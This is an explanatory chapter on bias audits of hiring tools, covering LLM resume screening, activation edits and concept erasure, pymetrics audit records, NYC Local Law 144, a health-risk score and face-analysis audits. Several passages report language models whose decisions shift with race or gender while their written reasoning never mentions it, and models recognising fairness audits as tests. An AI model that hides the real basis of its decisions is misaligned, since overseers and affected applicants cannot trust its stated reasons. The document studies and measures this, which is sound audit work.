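Customers of a language model can change the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to ignore race and gender. Someone who has the model's weights can edit its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Another option is an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks those that break a rule. A filter can stop a slur, but it isn't suited to finding unequal selection rates, because a single "reject" looks the same whether or not the applicant's sex played a part.

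In 2023, two research teams found that instructions in the prompt could nearly eliminate race and gender gaps in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held when the prompt resembled a real employer's. They gave models 111 real CVs from information technology, changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles.

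With a bare prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For one smaller model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. An 11-point gap fails the four-fifths rule whenever the higher of the two rates is below 55%.

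All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the most obvious possible cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, from the prompt. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering closed the gaps, but not when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that closes the gaps with one prompt will do so with another.

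*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated Japanese company. Five models favoured women, and all five still did when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The models got their information about gender mainly from the name, which suggests that removing it would work better than asking the models to ignore it.

But removing the name leaves proxies in place, as deleting the sex column did. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models had inferred race.

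### Removing a direction from the model

Research on word embeddings gives reason for caution about editing a model's internal numbers. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have lists that are close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They treated the difference between the lists for "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removed it from words that should be gender-neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

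In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that the correction had mostly hidden the bias. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embedding and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It predicted the original association of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the correction.

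They also tested a preventive method, designed to concentrate gender in a single number during training so that users could then discard it. The classifier was even more accurate, at 96.5%. Intervening during training didn't help, because both methods targeted the same gender direction and left the rest of the pattern in place.

Later methods have the same weakness if they remove only linear information. LEACE, for example, makes the average list of numbers identical for both groups. Suppose one number is always 0 for men, −1 for half the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but anyone whose number isn't 0 must be a woman. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, a classifier still identified gender with 96.3% accuracy in word embeddings and 98.6% in short biographies.

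Nonlinear methods reduced the figure for word embeddings to about 53%, close to chance, but they also lowered the correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human judgements from 0.70 to below 0.60. LEACE had left it at 0.69.

Karvonen and Marks used a linear edit on language models. They ran each model on simple invented cases, compared its average activations for the two groups, and took the difference as a direction u. At every layer and for every word, they then changed the activations v to

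v − (v·u − b) × u

where v·u is how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average is 3 for male names and 1 for female names, the edit sets the value to 2 for everyone. They did this for both race and gender.

The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from cases unrelated to the real CVs. It also reduced the preference for candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Since the researchers had derived the race direction from other signals, this reduction is evidence that the models had treated the college as a sign of race.

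Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint left the last two models unable to give valid answers.

As with the methods Gonen and Goldberg tested, a nonlinear rule might well recover race or gender from what remains after this edit. But Karvonen and Marks wanted to change the model's decisions, not to erase every trace of the attribute. If the edited model were trained further on an employer's past hiring decisions, it could learn to use the remaining traces.

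The edit also requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks applied it to four open models but couldn't apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. A customer of a commercial model would need the provider to make the edit.

### Newer models

The direction of the gaps has changed since the first popular chatbots. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 14 models the same kind of paired applications that economists have long sent to human employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

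Among 24,024 pairs of one white and one Black candidate, GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The callback rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for white candidates, compared with 1.6 points in a field experiment with large US companies. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

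Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to improve models' behavior first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. But they tested only one model from 2023, so their results show little about that generation as a whole. The experiment also can't separate the effect of those efforts from that of other changes between models.

Tests on still newer models have found smaller differences. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, ranked, or accepted or rejected applications that differed only in names signalling race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the Black-white gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points,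 and the margin of error excluded gaps much above half a point.

These figures are averages over five models. One of them, Qwen3.5, had favoured Black candidates by 1.0 point in the experiment of Gao and colleagues. If only one model had a gap of that size, the average would be 0.2 points, which the newer test couldn't rule out. Vohra and Ravikiran also used minimal prompts, without the company details that had made the gaps reappear in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Their result is good news about current models in simple settings, but it doesn't show that those models would also avoid gaps when prompts include such details.

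The design of such an audit can determine its result. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four copies of the same application under names that suggested different races. The models tied them every time, but they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of different quality.

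The order of the candidates affected the rankings at least as much as their names did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, comparable to the largest effect of race or gender. An employer can shuffle the order so that it doesn't systematically favour anyone.

Even a small difference in average ratings can matter if the employer uses a strict cut-off. Suppose a model gives 10 points to 50% of men and 40% of women, and 9 points to everyone else. The averages are 9.5 for men and 9.4 for women. If only candidates with 10 points make the shortlist, the impact ratio is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes this problem in a test of 18 models on anonymised CVs with subtle sociocultural markers. Several models treated the groups similarly on average but were still far from the ideal when they scored candidates and drew up a shortlist. The same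 models mostly did better when they compared two candidates directly.

### Reasons that leave out the attribute

The reasoning that a language model writes before it answers may not reveal discrimination to an employer who reads it. Karvonen and Marks looked for mentions of race or gender in the reasoning of models whose decisions showed a significant gap. They searched for keywords and had another model review the text, but found no mentions. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had received special training in reasoning, changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the race or gender signal, but its reasoning never acknowledged the signal. With 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgement could still be up to about 5%.

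In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into an automatic search. One language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decisions. Software then writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and the audited model decides on both. An attribute is classed as an unmentioned influence if it significantly shifts the decisions but the model cites it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Even "religion is not a factor" counts as a mention, which makes the test lenient towards the model.

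The researchers applied the search to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant because of their debts compared with their income. It approved the other, who had the same debts and income, because creditworthiness outweighed the debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

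Most of the shifts in hiring were 3 to 5 points. The unmentioned effects of gender all favoured women, and those of race all favoured minorities. The search also found influences that a standard audit might not look for, such as a formal writing style in loan applications.

The rate of mentions varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage and sometimes noted that it was irrelevant. Whether a response mentions an attribute therefore doesn't prove whether the model discriminated.

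The search is fairly reliable. When Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply biases secretly, the search found 34 of 40. It never flagged an openly stated bias as secret. But it can find only attributes that the first model suggests. And because it reports only influences that models rarely mention, its results don't show how often models mention their biases in general.

Other experiments compared reasoning and answers without changing an applicant's details. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. At 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only about a third of the variation in bias in the answers. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), researchers read 257 pieces of reasoning and found that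 explicit gender bias was one of several behaviours that went with biased answers.

Asking models for reasons doesn't reliably reduce discrimination either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, it made some models fairer and others less fair. A reader can find the stated reasons sensible and still miss the discrimination, as with the feature-attribution charts in the last section. An auditor learns more by changing the attribute and counting how often the decision changes.

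### Auditing through an interface

Measuring the gap between groups by counting a model's answers takes many queries, and providers charge for them. *Audit Me If You Can* describes a way to use fewer by adapting Yan and Zhang's active auditing to language models. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the answers received so far, one with the largest gap between groups consistent with those answers and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the cases where the two disagree most, and repeats the process.

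The researchers tested this on a toxic-comment detector that they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's professions from their biographies. They compared how well each model ranked positive cases above negative ones in different groups. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error below a given limit.

| Audited model and allowed error | Chosen queries | Random queries, balanced by group |
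|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments, 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies, 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies, 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

Choosing the queries reduced the number needed most when the auditor needed a precise answer and the bias was severe. For GPT-4.1-mini with the looser limit, the reduction was less than a third. The auditor also needs a large pool of real cases whose groups and correct answers are known, which is often harder to obtain than the queries.

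Cheaper audits would be easier to repeat, which matters because commercial models change often. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups, varying only the founder's name and university. The first round was in September 2025 and the last in October 2026. By then, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first round, and a third was no longer available through the channel Facchini used. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

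Every model favoured elite graduates in every round. A customer who relied on the first audit would have been right about this preference but wrong about how strong it was in the model in use. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than promised.

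## Records of hiring tools in use

Most of the tests so far used benchmark data or invented applicants, because vendors of hiring software rarely show outsiders how their tools treat real people. Pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013 that screened job applicants with online games, was an exception. It checked its models for bias before release, paid university researchers to audit that process, and later gave another team its recommendations on about four million applications. These records show the results of one preventive method at 156 employers.

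### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The model received data on how they played, but not their names, CVs, race or sex.

To build a model, pymetrics asked at least 50 of the client's current employees who performed well in the role to play the same games. It used them as positive examples and random players from its own database as negative examples. The model, a support vector machine, therefore learned to recognise people who played like the client's successful staff. If the client had hired or promoted unfairly, the group of successful staff reflected that, which is a form of label bias.

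Each applicant got a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, which was 58% of applicants on average. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

To prevent discrimination, a data scientist tested models before release on a separate set of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, who had reported their race and sex. Software searched for the combination of game features that predicted well with the least disparity. If a model failed the four-fifths rule, the data scientist retrained it. If no model passed, the company either asked the client to reconsider which employees the model should imitate or released nothing.

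### What the 2020 audit could confirm

In summer 2020, four researchers from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' process for generating its models. They published the results with four pymetrics employees in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021). The company funded the work. According to the auditors' own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, it paid the university a grant in advance, so payment couldn't depend on the findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from the company and had the right to publish bad results.

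The auditors read the source code and working files for seven completed models. pymetrics had chosen five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly and didn't use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client, supplying manipulated employee data to try to get a biased model past the test. Each attempt produced either a model that passed or no model. They also found that players of different races had skipped different amounts of the games, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with median values. Other ways of filling them did not substantially change the ratios.

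One weakness was that the software didn't stop a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered this reasonable protection.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, whose agreed scope excluded questioning the four-fifths rule and testing combinations of race and sex. They didn't examine whether the games predicted job performance, and they couldn't establish that the players in the test set resembled the people who would apply for a given job. They thought the second limitation tolerable because pymetrics said it re-tested released models every year on their actual applicants and replaced any that failed. But the audit didn't cover those re-tests either, so nobody independent had checked the main safeguard against an unrepresentative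 test set.

### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied what the models did after release. Their records, from December 2018 to December 2022, cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but couldn't veto the findings.

They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Some differences in hundreds of tests will be significant by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

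| | Selection rate, all positions together | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |

The recommendations pass the four-fifths rule for every group when all positions are pooled, but after correction they fail it for Black applicants in more than a tenth of the positions tested. Without the correction, they would fail in 136 positions, or 17.6%. The corrected share was 16.7% in computing and mathematical jobs and 3.1% in sales.

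Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on them, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The second figure is higher because some people applied more than once. Someone who applied to one such position and one other counts as an affected applicant, although only half of their applications were affected. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, mistakenly gives the first figure, rounded to 26%, as a share of applicants.

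Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the failing positions. Another 11,513 of these would have led to a recommendation if pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points.

Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one. But 44% of applications by Black women went to positions with adverse impact on them relative to the combination of race and sex selected at the highest rate. This test is stricter than the one for race alone, because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest rate. It also covers the combinations that the 2020 audit left out.

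Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which for Black applicants meant 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect their totals to be too low, and the number of people affected is almost certainly an undercount. Percentages such as the 10.6% could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't.

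### How a total hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

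Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the selection rates are exactly equal when the jobs are combined. A Black applicant for the finance job does not benefit when the vendor's tool favors Black applicants for the warehouse job, so US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all positions and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

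Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that the real data roughly followed this pattern. The published figures suggest that large reversals were rare, though, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution would have been enough to hide the problem, because a gap of 29 points on 26% of applications averages about 7.5 points across all of them. With no gap elsewhere and a highest rate of 58.3%, the overall ratio would still have been 0.87.

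### One set of results for many employers

A disparity in one vendor's models can also affect the same person's applications for several jobs. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, 42 of which were used for more than one employer.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to the employers' reliance on the same vendor. For comparison, they analysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as would be expected if the companies had decided independently.

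The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed their applications to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Several employers might each reject a weak candidate for good reasons, and the study had no measure of applicants' quality that could separate those rejections from the effect of the vendor.

In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 applicants, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when applicants chose among jobs that people like them had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

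### Why models that had passed failed later

Small test samples can't explain much of the gaps between racial groups at the failing positions. If a test set of 10,000 players is divided equally among five racial groups, and about half of each group passes, chance moves the ratio between two groups' pass rates by only about 0.06 in either direction. A 29-point gap means a ratio of 0.71 even if the most selected group was always recommended, and a lower ratio if it wasn't.

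It is more plausible that the test players differ from the real applicants. A model that treats groups equally in one population may not do so in another, as with the medical models tested at new hospitals. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, add that matching the racial make-up of the applicants isn't enough, because the people within each group must also resemble the real applicants in everything the model uses.

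Suppose a model recommends people who take risks quickly in a game. Among the test players, half of the Black players and half of the white players do this, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1. The employer then advertises a trading job, and 70% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants take risks quickly. The ratio falls to 0.64, though the model is the same. pymetrics drew its test players from people who had applied for other jobs at other companies, and one model often had to serve several positions. A single passing test result before release therefore had to hold for several groups of applicants.

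Using a threshold as a target makes such failures more likely. A model that recommends 50% of one group and 41% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, but it fails if the second rate drops by two points. According to its documentation, pymetrics chose the least biased model when several predicted equally well. But it could release any model above 0.8, and a small change in applicants could make a model just above 0.8 fail. Picking the best of many models by their results on one test set also favours those that happened to suit that set.

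The ratio between two groups' acceptance rates also depends on the employer's cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with the same spread and averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. An employer that accepts the top 50% of the higher-scoring group accepts 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If it accepts only the top 10%, it accepts 7% of the other group, and the ratio is 0.69. pymetrics tested its standard models at two cut-offs, but some clients used finer grades than "recommended" and "not recommended". Differences in cut-off can't account for the failures in the 2026 study, which used the 0.5 cut-off throughout, but a client that interviewed only the highest scorers could have seen wider gaps than the study reports.

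### A test after the fact and a goal in advance

Raghavan and Kim trace these problems to a change in the purpose of the four-fifths rule. US agencies introduced it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine more closely. Used this way, the rule is applied after hiring, to data on the people who actually applied, and a low ratio leads to further questions rather than a finding of discrimination.

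A developer who uses the four-fifths rule as an objective has software find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. The developer also chooses the test data, and could pass without changing the model by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test set. The auditors found no sign that pymetrics did this, but a regulator who sees only the ratio can't tell whether a developer adjusted the model or the test set.

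Such a target also gives the developer no reason to find out why a gap arises. Because the ratio does not measure whether the recommendations are right, a model that recommends people at random passes easily.

Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that because the selection-rate test ignores outcomes, it doesn't depend on labels that may be biased, as equalized odds does. This is a good reason to keep the test for a model that picks applicants who resemble a firm's current staff. The test can also lead vendors to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, which often exists.

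Some tests are possible only before release, when the developer can use its own data with known outcomes. Once the tool is in use, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Raghavan and Kim therefore want developers to report how accurate the model is for each group and whether the same score corresponds to the same outcomes in each, as well as selection rates. They also argue that passing an audit shouldn't protect a firm from later claims, because that would reward firms for choosing convenient test data.

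### What the records leave open

The 2026 study shows that pymetrics's preventive step didn't guarantee equal treatment in use, but not whether the step helped. Without it, the number of positions that failed might have been 82 or 300. Measuring its effect would require training models for the same positions without the bias check and running both versions on the same applicants. That would be feasible, since the researchers' simulation ran stored game results through existing models, but it would need the vendor's cooperation.

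The study also had no data on job performance, so it can't show whether performance justified the models' preferences or whether a fairer model would have served the employer just as well. Bana suggested in the interview that employers let a random sample of applicants past the screen and see how they do. That would supply the missing data, but employers would have to interview some people the model would have rejected.

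The cause of the disparities is also unknown. Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In one game, for example, players pop balloons to show how much risk they accept, which she said may mean something different to a person near the poverty line. She also suspected that the employees the models imitated weren't very diverse. The study can't test either idea, and it cautions that other vendors' tools, such as those that read CVs, may behave differently.

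### Compulsory audits in New York City

pymetrics volunteered for its audit. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made audits compulsory for some automated hiring and promotion tools, and it took effect in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out three conditions. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. A minimum impact ratio isn't among these conditions, so a tool can have a valid audit with poor results.

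The audits compare selection rates by race and sex, but they can also repeat the mistake of pooling. A vendor may supply records from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that the city's worked example appears to merge all of them, across positions and employers. Applied to the complete pymetrics records, that method would have produced a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without revealing the 82 positions.

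Few audits have appeared. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) searched for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116. They may have missed some, because the documents were very hard to find and extract figures from.

The low number of published audits doesn't prove that most employers broke the law, because the law's scope is narrow. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, for example because the employer relies solely on a tool's score, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the city's rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is named after the result, which is that an outsider can't tell whether a company with no published audit uses no such tool,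 considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

The city's own enforcement had the same problem. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and criticises how the department handled complaints. Relying on complaints is weak in any case, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

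The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. The council has ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

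## Repairs to systems in health care, face analysis and candidate search

The pymetrics records show disparities, but not what caused them or what a repair would have achieved. For three other commercial systems, researchers or the owner measured a disparity before and after a change. In health care, they changed the outcome that the model predicts. In face analysis, the vendors released new models. In candidate search, LinkedIn rearranged the results without changing its model.

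### A health score that predicted spending

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. At the hospital where they worked, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol the others above the 55th percentile.

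The researchers had unusually good access. They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the insurance claims that the model used as inputs, and medical records that showed how ill each patient was. They also knew what the model was trained to predict. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

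An ordinary audit of selection rates would have wrongly indicated bias against white patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The selection rate was therefore about 4.45% for Black patients and 2.80% for white patients, an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients. Comparing the model's scores for pairs of patients who differed only in race would have shown no difference, because race wasn't an input. Checking the predictions against cost, the vendor's own target, would also have shown little disparity. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

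That target caused the problem. The model predicted medical costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one. An auditor who had only the scores and the medical records could have found the disparity, but would have had to guess its cause.

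### What a new target changed

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
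| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The hospital would have become somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, but the loss would have been limited because sick patients are usually expensive too.

According to the paper's abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This larger figure comes from a simulation, not a new model. The researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They never made the reverse exchange, and they used the conditions that patients actually had, which nobody knows when the score is calculated. The 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the target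 can do.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the vendor, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the vendor tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was also measured in a trial, not in the care that patients received. The researchers and the vendor hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product, but the paper doesn't report a release.

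A hospital that can't change its vendor's model can still reduce the disparity by using a model of illness to choose among patients with similar scores. Doctors were supposed to use their own judgement about most patients, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Using the researchers' illness model to choose the sickest patients at each level of the vendor's score would have raised the share to 26.9%. With the illness model alone, it would have been 29.2%.

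Researchers later tried to identify biased targets before anyone builds a product on them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on the same three candidate targets. They report that 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, were enough to identify the least biased target. This sample was 3% of the available data. The method doesn't need a finished model, but it needs each patient's race and can compare only recorded outcomes.

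### Face analysis before and after an outside audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They had no more access than any customer. In April and May 2017 they submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They assembled this collection themselves because about 80% of the people in one existing test set, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. A dermatologist determined the skin types.

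The services' overall error rates were between 6% and 12%, but they misclassified between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs were one possible explanation, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose official portraits were consistent in pose and lighting. All the people Microsoft's service misclassified in those portraits were darker-skinned women.

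The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, without naming any company in the text, and published the names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within about seven months, and IBM did so after 66 days. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
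|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

As accuracy for darker-skinned women improved, each audited company's total error rate also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points.

The audit probably prompted at least some of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and Amazon and Kairos, which were not included in the first audit, still had error rates in 2018 like those of the audited companies a year earlier. But Amazon and Kairos aren't a proper control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. The audited companies might also have released better versions that year without the audit.

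New training data probably contributed too. IBM said in its announcement that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos made similar statements. But the companies didn't disclose what data they had added or what else they had changed. Because the auditors could only query the models, they could establish that the new ones were better but not why.

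IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs, much lower than the auditors found. IBM counted only answers in which the software's confidence was above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so leaving out uncertain answers can exclude many of the cases in which the disparity occurs. A customer who acts on every answer would see an error rate closer to 17%.

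A better result on one task is also weak evidence of better results on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

To make its data more varied, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to take part in face recognition research. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, warn that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect, especially when the data are as sensitive as faces and the technology is often used in questionable ways. By then the debate was no longer only about accuracy. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States,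 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time.

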